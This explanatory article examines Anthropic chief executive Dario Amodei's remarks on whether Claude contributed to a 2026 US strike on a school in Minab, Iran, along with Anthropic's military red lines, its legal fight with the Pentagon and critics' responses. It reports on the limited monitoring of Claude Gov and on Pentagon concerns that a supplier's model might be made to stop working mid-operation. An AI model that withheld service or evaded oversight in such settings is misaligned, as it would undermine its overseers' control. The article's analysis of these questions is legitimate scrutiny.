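# Dario Amodei's remarks on Claude and the Minab school strike, and the criticism of them

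## The strike, the company and the question put to its chief executive

Dario Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops the artificial intelligence (AI) model Claude. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 10 June 2026, he said he did not know what role Claude had played in a US missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. His answer, and his smile as he gave it, drew criticism. The answer also added to a wider debate, described in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026), about how much technology companies should know about the military use of their tools and whether they should be accountable for outputs that lead to mistakes.

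The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026 with air strikes across the country. That day US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children.

### Anthropic and Claude

Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. He says he left because of distrust and dishonesty, according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of the longer version of the Bloomberg interview. Anthropic has built its reputation on concern for AI safety, and it has also sought military work from early on. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's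 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

By early 2026 that use was extensive. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been the first developer of leading AI models to put them on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. He did not name target selection, though intelligence analysis and operational planning both contribute to it.

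Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the two uses Amodei calls the company's red lines. He presented them as narrow exceptions. In remarks to CBS News reported by Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*, he said that the company accepted 98 to 99 percent of the military's uses and that he knew of no real case in which a user had run up against either limit.

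Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The developer then trains them further, on sample answers and on ratings of their own answers, so that they follow instructions. When a user enters a question, a document or a picture, the model produces a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of everything before it. These models can summarize a long file, translate, write computer code or describe a photograph.

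Language models also have a weakness that matters in intelligence work. A model relies only on its training data and on what the user or the surrounding software gives it. It can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and its summary of an out-of-date file will probably be out of date too. Connecting the model to live databases reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the databases may also be wrong.

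Military staff can use Claude without opening it as a chatbot. In the Iran war they reportedly used it through the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir, which combined Claude with other AI tools. Some military AI is not a language model. Image-recognition software, for example, marks vehicles or buildings in drone footage. A report that "AI" contributed to a strike therefore does not show which program did what.

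### How a military chooses a target

Armed forces organize this work differently and keep much of the detail secret, but the steps come in broadly the same order. First, someone finds a place of possible military interest. The lead may come from satellite or drone pictures, an intercepted call, an informant, or a file that analysts opened years earlier and may not have kept up to date.

Analysts then fix the coordinates of the place and work out what stands there, who uses it and for what. Under the law of war, a building is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks normally meets this test, but a school, even one that shares a wall with a barracks, does not unless an armed force has put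 it to military use.

Staff then compare the coordinates with what US forces call a no-strike list, which records protected sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. They look for recent images, estimate how many civilians the explosion might kill or injure, and consult a military lawyer. The law of war requires those who plan a strike to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to limit harm to civilians, a duty called precautions in attack. Comparing coordinates with the list won't identify a school if nobody has entered it or if someone has entered the wrong coordinates.

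An authorized commander then weighs the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and approves the strike, refuses it or sends the file back for more work. After approval, a crew launches the weapon, and analysts later study the damage. The process may take minutes for a moving vehicle, but it can take weeks or months for a building in a planned campaign, where approval may come well before launch.

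Software can help at each of these stages. Image recognition can search more pictures than any team of analysts could look at. A language model can read thousands of reports and summarize what they contain about one address. Other programs can compare coordinates with the no-strike list, flag an image as old, estimate the reach of a blast, rank candidate targets or match each one with an available weapon. Manson and Chang report that Maven, with Claude and other tools inside it, helped generate "points of interest" for US forces in Iran, support decisions and speed up processes. Their description covers several stages of the work and does not tie Claude to a particular one.

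The approval is the one step that current practice reserves for a person. Software can still shape the decision, because the commander usually relies on a file that other people and programs have prepared, and rarely has independent knowledge of the building. If the file wrongly lists the building as a military headquarters and contains no evidence to the contrary, the commander may not find the error even by reading carefully.

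### Decision support and full autonomy

A decision-support system gathers, ranks or summarizes information for a person who then decides. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on the particular attack. Amodei made the same distinction in his February statement, where he defined full autonomy as taking people out of the process entirely, so that a machine both picks and attacks the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, in force since 2012 and revised in 2023, applies a similar test.

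Partially autonomous weapons fall between the two, such as a drone that a pilot steers towards a vehicle and that then follows it by itself. Amodei said such weapons were in use in Ukraine and called them vital to the defence of democracy. He opposed fully autonomous weapons for now, saying that today's AI is not reliable enough for them and that proper safeguards do not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

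The Tomahawk, the type of cruise missile that struck the school, is highly automated but falls outside the definition because it flies to coordinates that people have chosen. It navigates there by itself over hundreds of kilometres. The dispute is about who, or what, picks the target.

Under these definitions, the classification depends only on whether a person decided on the particular attack, not on how much of the earlier work a program did or how long the person spent on the file. An officer who studies fresh images for an hour and an officer who approves a ranked list after a glance are both using decision support. The distinction is real, since it separates systems that can kill without anyone's consent from systems that cannot. But the standard is rather low, and a strike can meet it even when software did nearly all of the analysis behind it.

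### The dispute with the Pentagon and what followed

The interview took place during a lawsuit. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both red lines. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, gives the sequence of meetings and orders that followed. The main dates are these:

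- 24 to 26 February 2026: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work.
- 28 February: The war on Iran began, hours after the ban, as Ma notes, and US missiles hit the school in Minab.
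- 3 to 6 March: Hegseth made the designation formal, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- 8 April: A federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while the case went on.
- 10 June: Bloomberg published Amodei's remarks on the strike. A photograph caption in Egypt Independent dates an interview session for the programme to 30 April.
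- 13 July: Members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- 27 August: A federal judge in San Francisco struck down the blacklisting, according to Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.
- 25 September: The Washington appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one.
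- October to early December: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a request that Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that it would probably agree. In early December the war was in its tenth month.

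The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record offered to justify the measures "slim." The appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the designation made under a 2018 procurement-security law, rejected the retaliation claim. Its majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both cases concerned the government's right to exclude a supplier, not how US forces had used Claude in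 Iran.

The ban also did not take Claude out of service before the strike, because Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. On 5 March, with the war under way, Amodei promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government permitted. The BBC did not report until October that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, including Claude in Maven. Its article also ran in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The order of 27 February is therefore not evidence that Claude was absent from US systems on the 28th, or that it had a part in choosing the school.

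When Amodei spoke to Bloomberg, Anthropic was suing the department whose strike the interviewer was asking about, and he still hoped to keep it as a customer. The appeals court heard argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That was less than three weeks after the interview, if the caption's date of 30 April holds for this part of the conversation. Amodei had already written in the March statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should take part in them.

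His answer to Bloomberg leaves three questions open. The first is what public sources establish about Claude's role in the Minab strike. The second is whether Amodei was right that Anthropic could not know, that a human made the final decision and that the use broke none of the company's rules. The third is which criticisms the evidence supports.

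## What Amodei said, checked against Anthropic's own rules

Bloomberg published the interview in several versions. A news article by Manson and Chang and a 47-minute film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), appeared on 10 June. A 70-minute version followed on 17 June, with more than eleven minutes on military use and the red lines. Bloomberg also posted a short clip about the school. The published quotations agree in substance, but one difference in wording matters.

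### The exchange with Emily Chang

Chang, who presents Bloomberg's programme The Circuit, asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. Amodei began with "we don't have access to", broke off, and then said "we don't know exactly how these models were used." He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen." He said he thought the military had followed a principle "that we have established" in this case, that "a human makes the final decision." He added that he did not know "what role Claude or any other AI had", and that if the strike did not show why the principle was so important, he did not know what would.

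Amodei's remark about the red lines comes from the video. *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls* (Paul, 2026), a short item on the news app Inshorts, quoted him as telling Chang that she was describing a "use case that doesn't even violate our red lines." Manson and Chang instead reported him as saying that the use did not violate the company's policies. These claims differ because Anthropic has two red lines and a much longer usage policy.

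Amodei did not confirm that the military used Claude in the strike, though Paul's headline reads as if he had. He told Chang that he did not know what Claude had done, and he was judging the kind of use she had asked him about.

Chang also asked Amodei whether he was comfortable with Claude's part in hitting more targets and killing people more quickly. Amodei replied that he supported making the US military more effective, because being "stronger" deters wars rather than causing them. He said that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers", and repeated that a human makes the final decision. He argued that military AI could help avoid a third world war and defend Taiwan against China, so long as nobody used it without limits or in ways that undermined democratic values.

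He also said that military decision makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times. In its description of the clip, which ran in Modern Ghana's *Dario Amodei Addresses Reports of Claude’s Role in US Military Strikes* (2026), Bloomberg presents him as conceding that such mistakes will happen and then defending AI in the military.

### What Anthropic could know

Amodei's claim not to know has the best documentary support of anything he said. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in her ruling of 27 August, set out the facts that neither side disputed, including that Anthropic cannot enforce its military terms by technical means and that it "does not have direct visibility into how [the Department of War] uses its model".

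The judge also described the arrangement behind this. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only limited monitoring, which records risk scores for users' prompts but cannot interrupt the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an analyst had asked Claude to summarize a file on a compound in Minab, Anthropic would have had no direct way to see the request or the answer.

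The government had at first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in use. Its case for calling the company a supply-chain risk relied on that argument, but it later backed away from it. Amodei had a legal reason to stress how little he could see, since any sign that Anthropic was watching military users would have helped the Pentagon in court. But the Pentagon, though his opponent, did not dispute that he could see little.

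Anthropic could have asked users or Palantir about what it couldn't see directly. It had promised in March that its engineers would keep supporting the military's use of Claude, so its staff probably had some contact with one or the other. The quotations Bloomberg printed don't show whether anyone asked.

Anthropic had reason to be wary of asking about Minab. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the September appeals court opinion, the Pentagon's case against the company included an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record describe the company raising concerns with Palantir about the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum, argued that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether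 Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. A question about Minab a few months later could have raised the same doubts.

Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* is hard to reconcile with Amodei's answer. In it, a source close to the company said Claude was in extensive use on the battlefield in Iran but denied that it drew up lists of targets. If the source had good grounds for the denial, somebody near Anthropic knew more about Claude's role than Amodei claimed to know. The source may equally have been repeating what Anthropic intended Claude to do, or what a partner had told the company.

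The denial also conflicts with a Wall Street Journal report. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quoted that report as listing "target identification" among Claude's uses during the strikes. An anonymous remark is weak evidence against a fact both sides accepted in court. Amodei's word "exactly" also leaves open the possibility that he knew roughly what Claude did in Iran but nothing about this strike.

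### Whether he could know that a human decided

Amodei said he thought a human had made the final decision, and also that he did not know what role any AI had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) argued that the two statements are difficult to reconcile, because someone who does not know how the military used the model cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle.

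That is too strong as a point of logic, because a person can know whether an officer approved the launch without knowing what software did to the file beforehand. Amodei also said "I think", which marks his statement as a belief. But the site was right about the evidence, because Anthropic could observe neither the approval nor Claude's part in the preparation.

He did have grounds for the belief. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred lethal autonomous warfare, so he could expect the users to keep a person in charge. In US practice, only an authorized commander can approve a strike. The weapon was a Tomahawk, which flies to coordinates that people have chosen. These facts make it very likely that a person approved the attack.

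None of this is evidence of what happened on 28 February. A contract term records what the customer promised, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which is a looser standard than a human decision on each attack. The directive also covers only weapons, not software that helps people choose targets. Amodei could not have checked who approved the strike, what material that person saw, how long they spent on it, or whether any of it came from Claude.

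He also described the principle as one "that we have established." If "we" means Anthropic, he overstated the company's role. The Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, nine years before he and his colleagues founded Anthropic. Anthropic's contribution was a ban in its contracts.

His remark that the strike illustrates the importance of the principle is harder to follow. If a human did make the final decision, the principle was in force when the children died, and human approval failed to stop an error. Amodei may have meant that machines acting alone would make such errors more often. He may also have meant that a human decision leaves somebody to hold responsible. The strike is weak support for either idea, because it doesn't show how an unsupervised system would have performed, and the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility when the interview appeared.

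His remark about terrible mistakes has a similar gap. Armed forces did make them long before they had AI, but by answering a question about Claude with that remark, Amodei treated the strike as a human error. Someone who does not know what Claude did cannot rule out that its output contributed.

### Which uses Anthropic forbids

The claim about the red lines follows almost directly from how Amodei had defined them. In his February statement, he limited the weapons red line to systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely." The other red line concerns surveillance inside the United States, so it does not apply to a missile strike in Iran.

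The strike would have crossed neither line if Claude had proposed the target and an officer had approved it after a glance, or if Claude had played no part. Amodei could therefore make the claim with some confidence without knowing anything about Claude's role, and readers can learn very little about the strike from it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much longer and stricter. As of late November 2026, it forbids customers to develop or operate software for "weapons functionalities of weapons systems, including targeting, fire control, or engagement." Its surveillance rules also list "battlefield management" as a forbidden way of tracking people. A private firm that built a target-ranking tool on Claude under these terms would almost certainly be breaking them.

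Anthropic does not hold every government customer to these terms. The policy reserves its right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an annotated copy of the terms, included this clause in April, before the interview appeared. The annotation warns that the published prohibitions may not apply to government customers, and that Anthropic has no public procedure for disclosing the exceptions it grants.

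The November text is only a rough guide to the rules in force on the day of the strike, because Anthropic revises the policy from time to time. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* quoted an older ban on using Claude to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons", a sentence that did not mention targeting.

The relevant terms for Minab are those Anthropic agreed for the Pentagon, which the public knows mainly through the courts. Judge Lin found that by January 2026 these terms had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." Her summary does not list help with targeting as either permitted or forbidden.

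| Rules | Customers they cover | What Anthropic forbids | Help with targeting when a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines, as Amodei stated them in February | US military and national security agencies | Fully autonomous weapons; mass domestic surveillance | Outside both red lines |
| Pentagon terms, as described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | The Pentagon and the partners whose platforms it uses | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans; possibly other uses | No known ban |
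| General usage policy, November 2026 | Customers without special terms | Weapons software, including targeting; battlefield management | Forbidden |

Bloomberg's paraphrase, that the use did not violate the company's policies, is therefore correct only if "policies" means the red lines or the Pentagon's terms. The general ban on targeting software does not prove that Anthropic broke its own rules, because the company had written itself an exception. The terms probably allowed assisted targeting, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the full contract.

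Anthropic sets a stricter standard of human review for civilian decisions in the same November policy. When a customer uses Claude to rank rental applications or to refuse a loan, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The applicant must also learn that AI was involved. Anthropic's published statement on weapons requires that a person stay involved, but sets no standard for how carefully an officer must review a strike before approving it. The Pentagon's terms may contain such a standard.

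### Leaving policy to the military

Amodei's remark about military decision makers resembles what he wrote in March but goes further. In March he distinguished "high-level usage areas", where Anthropic had its two exceptions, from "operational decision-making", which he left to the armed forces. On that view, a company may refuse to supply a whole category of weapon but should not second-guess particular strikes.

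In the interview, Amodei used the word "policy", which covers more than operations. Whether to field fully autonomous weapons is a policy question, and Anthropic had given up a government contract rather than leave that decision to the Pentagon. If he meant "policy" literally, he was conceding the point he had spent months defending, so he probably meant operations.

The looser wording still mattered, because Chang had asked about the speed and scale of the killing. How many targets a force should attack in a day, and how much attention each one needs, are general questions about the use of AI. They are broader than any particular strike, and neither red line covers them. Amodei left them to the military. He had some idea of the numbers, since according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the longer version of the conversation included a US official's figure of 5,000 targets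 a day with the help of language models.

Amodei's argument about deterrence is difficult to test against this war. His examples, Ukraine and Taiwan, involve a country defending itself against a stronger neighbour. He worried that Russia and China would analyse "all the intelligence with AI" while democracies could not. In Iran, the United States and Israel struck first, and US forces already had Claude. American strength did not prevent that war and may have made it easier to start. Even if Amodei is right that better AI would discourage an invasion of Taiwan, it does not follow that using AI to strike more targets in Iran made anyone safer.

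### How the dispute with the Pentagon unfolded

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also about who decides on such uses. According to Judge Lin's order, the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to remove all its restrictions, during talks about putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them and kept two. The Pentagon's demand came before Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of 9 January 2026, where accounts of the dispute often begin.

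From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

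Pentagon officials saw the limits as a danger in an emergency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in which a defence official said that Michael had asked at a January meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company, an answer that rankled. This is one side's account of a private conversation, but it explains the Pentagon's objection to needing a supplier's permission with only minutes to act.

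According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the 24 February meeting and called the company's concerns "understandable." He also told the visitors that no supplier would have a veto over his department, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February.

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would call it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Trump announced the ban in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic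 CEO Dario Amodei* reproduces the interview Amodei gave within hours of Hegseth's own announcement.

Press accounts date the designation differently because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March, and Amodei made the letter public on 5 March. Anthropic (2026) added in its appeal brief that a written determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March. When the missiles hit the school, Hegseth had announced the designation but had not yet formally made it.

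Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 procurement-security law to the appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. The Washington judges refused to suspend the other in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control of military purchasing in wartime. Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June, a week before Bloomberg published the interview. When the interview appeared, Amodei's company was therefore under one active designation and had a court order against the other.

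Judge Lin's final ruling in August went further than her first. She found that, with the argument about backdoor access gone, the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", based on the company's criticism in the press. She also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban.

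The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The appeals court in Washington read the statute it was applying more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it may "manipulate" a product to deny some of its functions, even with good intentions. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch." The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely.

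Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." The majority's reasoning does not conflict with what Amodei told Bloomberg, because a company can influence how its next model will behave and still be unable to see how an officer is using the current one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The appeals court had upheld the designation, and it stayed in force in the meantime.

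### Statements since June

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have said anything of substance about the Minab strike since the interview. The longer version that Bloomberg released on 17 June contained more of the same conversation and did not respond to the criticism. Fortune reported that Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing named the feud with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. Those warnings concern the business and do not explain how the military used Claude. Amodei does not seem to have withdrawn his stated belief that a human made the final decision, or to have published any evidence for it.

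## Who criticized the remarks, who defended them, and on what grounds

Some of Amodei's critics disliked his manner. Others thought that a company should know what its product does in a war, that he had shifted the blame to the military, that Anthropic's red lines permit too much, or that Anthropic should not sell AI for targeting at all.

Much of the best argument on both sides dates from March and April, before Bloomberg had published any of Amodei's interview remarks on Minab, and is about the use of Claude in Iran. There are few defences of the remarks themselves. Most come from Amodei, and the rest from people who were making a related point about the Pentagon.

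### The smile

Bloomberg had posted its short clip by 12 June, and excerpts spread on X over the next few days. On 13 June, Paul ended his summary for Inshorts by describing Amodei as "smiling awkwardly" while he spoke of the red lines. On 17 June, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Sparks Outrage After Smiling Through Question on Schoolgirls Killed* (2026) put the smile ahead of anything he said and reported that his reaction "quickly became the focus of public anger."

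The complaint is understandable, because Chang had asked about the deaths of some 120 children, and a smile at that moment can look like indifference. But people also smile when they are nervous or embarrassed, and Paul's word "awkwardly" fits that reading better. Amodei called the strike terrible in the same answer. A few seconds of video can't show for certain what he felt, and he does not seem to have explained the smile since.

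In the longer version of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he complained that his warnings about job losses "always get cut out of context to three seconds." He also said that people who make decisions under great pressure, such as surgeons and military officers, have to "maintain a basic sense of calm". Neither remark was about Minab, but they suggest that he tries to look composed in interviews, which may have hurt him here.

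The uproar is a rough sign of how much attention the remarks drew, but it doesn't measure how many people agreed with the criticism. Some people who follow AI closely were focused on other news that week. In *AI #173*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discussed at length the government's order against Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. He gave the Bloomberg interview one line, listing it as a conversation "from before Fable."

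### Not knowing how the military used Claude

Vijay Prashad, a historian and journalist who directs the Tricontinental Institute for Social Research, addressed the substance of Amodei's answer in a June essay in ScheerPost. He asked what oversight can mean if a company cannot find out how a military operation used its technology. He argued that outsiders have trouble judging a company's safeguards when its own executives can't tell where its product is used. This point is more awkward for Anthropic than for an ordinary contractor because Anthropic has built its reputation on caution.

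Manson and Chang described a "broader knowledge gap" among AI executives who sell to the US military, and cited earlier Bloomberg reporting that developers have little oversight of the tools they send into combat. Amodei's ignorance was therefore probably typical of the industry, which makes it less of a personal failing.

Amodei replied that Anthropic has no access to military use. The court record supports him, and the military itself may not know whether a particular strike used AI. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, investigated a US air strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. But a spokesperson has since told Airwars that the military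 cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine-learning algorithms.

If US forces can't tell, a supplier outside their classified networks is unlikely to do better. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Amodei neglected to look something up, but it does little to address the objection from Prashad, who opposes companies supplying AI under such conditions at all.

Anthropic could also require the Pentagon, as a condition of sale, to log what Claude contributed to each target file and keep the log for investigators, without asking to see it. The company was willing to lose its contract over two limits, so it had some bargaining power. Its full terms with the Pentagon are not public and may already include such a requirement.

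### Passing the blame to "a human"

Amnesty International USA criticized Amodei on 25 June for what he said about responsibility. In *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), Amanda Klasing, the group's national director for government relations and advocacy, said he had admitted not knowing whether or how the military used his company's software to select targets, but was still "quick to shift blame to the military", and in particular to an unnamed "human."

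The wording may have shaped her reaction. Amnesty International USA quoted Amodei as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude." That is firmer than the sentence Manson and Chang printed, in which he said he thought the principle of human decision had been obeyed. Someone who heard only the firmer version would have thought he was assigning responsibility for a strike he claimed to know almost nothing about.

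Klasing directed most of her criticism at the Pentagon rather than Amodei. She argued that US forces had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, "whether the Pentagon used artificial intelligence or not." Soon after the attack, Amnesty and several news organizations verified that the building had been a school for years, and the Pentagon had far better means of finding this out beforehand. She called on the Pentagon to include the use of AI in its investigation, publish its findings, and reinstate its programmes for reducing civilian harm.

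Amnesty and Amodei agree that the military is responsible. They disagree about whether saying so is enough from the head of a company whose product may have contributed to the strike.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, made the fullest case for holding the military responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Her argument is the best independent support for part of Amodei's answer, though she was not defending that answer, since she wrote seven weeks before the interview appeared.

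She began with two US strikes in Afghanistan that happened before the Pentagon had Claude. A 2015 strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She also cited a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

The Pentagon had started to act on such findings. After an August 2022 plan, it hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm and set up offices for them. Under Hegseth, it eliminated the posts and closed the offices. Crootof blamed the school strike on a bad process for choosing targets, and concluded that it would be a mistake to blame the technology even if an investigation confirmed that AI had played a role.

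She also argued that private companies shouldn't be expected to guard against the misuse of military AI. She said contractors usually have a strong incentive to talk up their products, and the government protects them from product liability, so others bear the consequences when the products fail. She saw Anthropic's public warning that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons as a rare exception and a reason for alarm about the Pentagon.

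Amodei could accept most of this, but Crootof challenged human approval, which he had offered as the main safeguard. She wrote that "ensuring a human is in the loop is not a solution", because people tend to defer to machines. Her point about liability also weakens his position, because a company that does not pay for its product's mistakes has less reason to find out about them.

Prashad made Klasing's complaint in more general terms. He wrote that an engineer builds the tool, a contractor installs it, an analyst reads the output, an officer authorizes the strike and a politician approves the war, so that "everyone participates, and no one is accountable." He noted that humans also made the final decisions when the United States bombed villages in Vietnam and invaded Iraq, and he wanted to know how AI shapes the choices that reach human decision-makers.

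He is right that a signature shows little about how a target came to the officer for approval, but that doesn't mean nobody is accountable. Crootof and Klasing both name an institution that could have prevented the deaths, and Klasing calls for prosecutions where the evidence supports them.

### Red lines that permit such a use

The clearest criticism of Anthropic's limits came from people involved in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on safety using 37 indicators, including a new one on military use of AI. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford.

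The panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a "reported link" to the Minab strike, and the index advised the company to set up stronger safeguards for military use. The panel still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+, and the highest grade for current harms, the category that covers military use, a B-.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a week before Bloomberg published Amodei's remarks, so the criticism was not a judgment of the interview, although the institute's staff quoted the remarks in the introduction. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the seven panelists raised Minab or how much it affected their grades. The panel did not investigate Claude's role. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, traced the reported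 link to a March article in the Washington Post.

Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, responded to Amodei's remarks by telling Krishan that Anthropic's safeguards cover use cases and not outcomes. "Even if Claude actually made a mistake there," she said, "it's not against the red lines." Her reading of the red lines is correct and matches Amodei's, but she took it as evidence that the limits are badly drawn, while he had offered it as a reassurance.

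One practical argument for limits on uses is that a customer can know in advance whether it is about to breach one. A rule about outcomes, such as a ban on helping to strike schools, would mostly repeat the law of war, and a supplier would learn of a breach only after people had died. But a company could also set rules for the process, such as a maximum age for satellite images or a minimum standard of human review. Nong's objection is strongest as a complaint that the red lines include no such rules.

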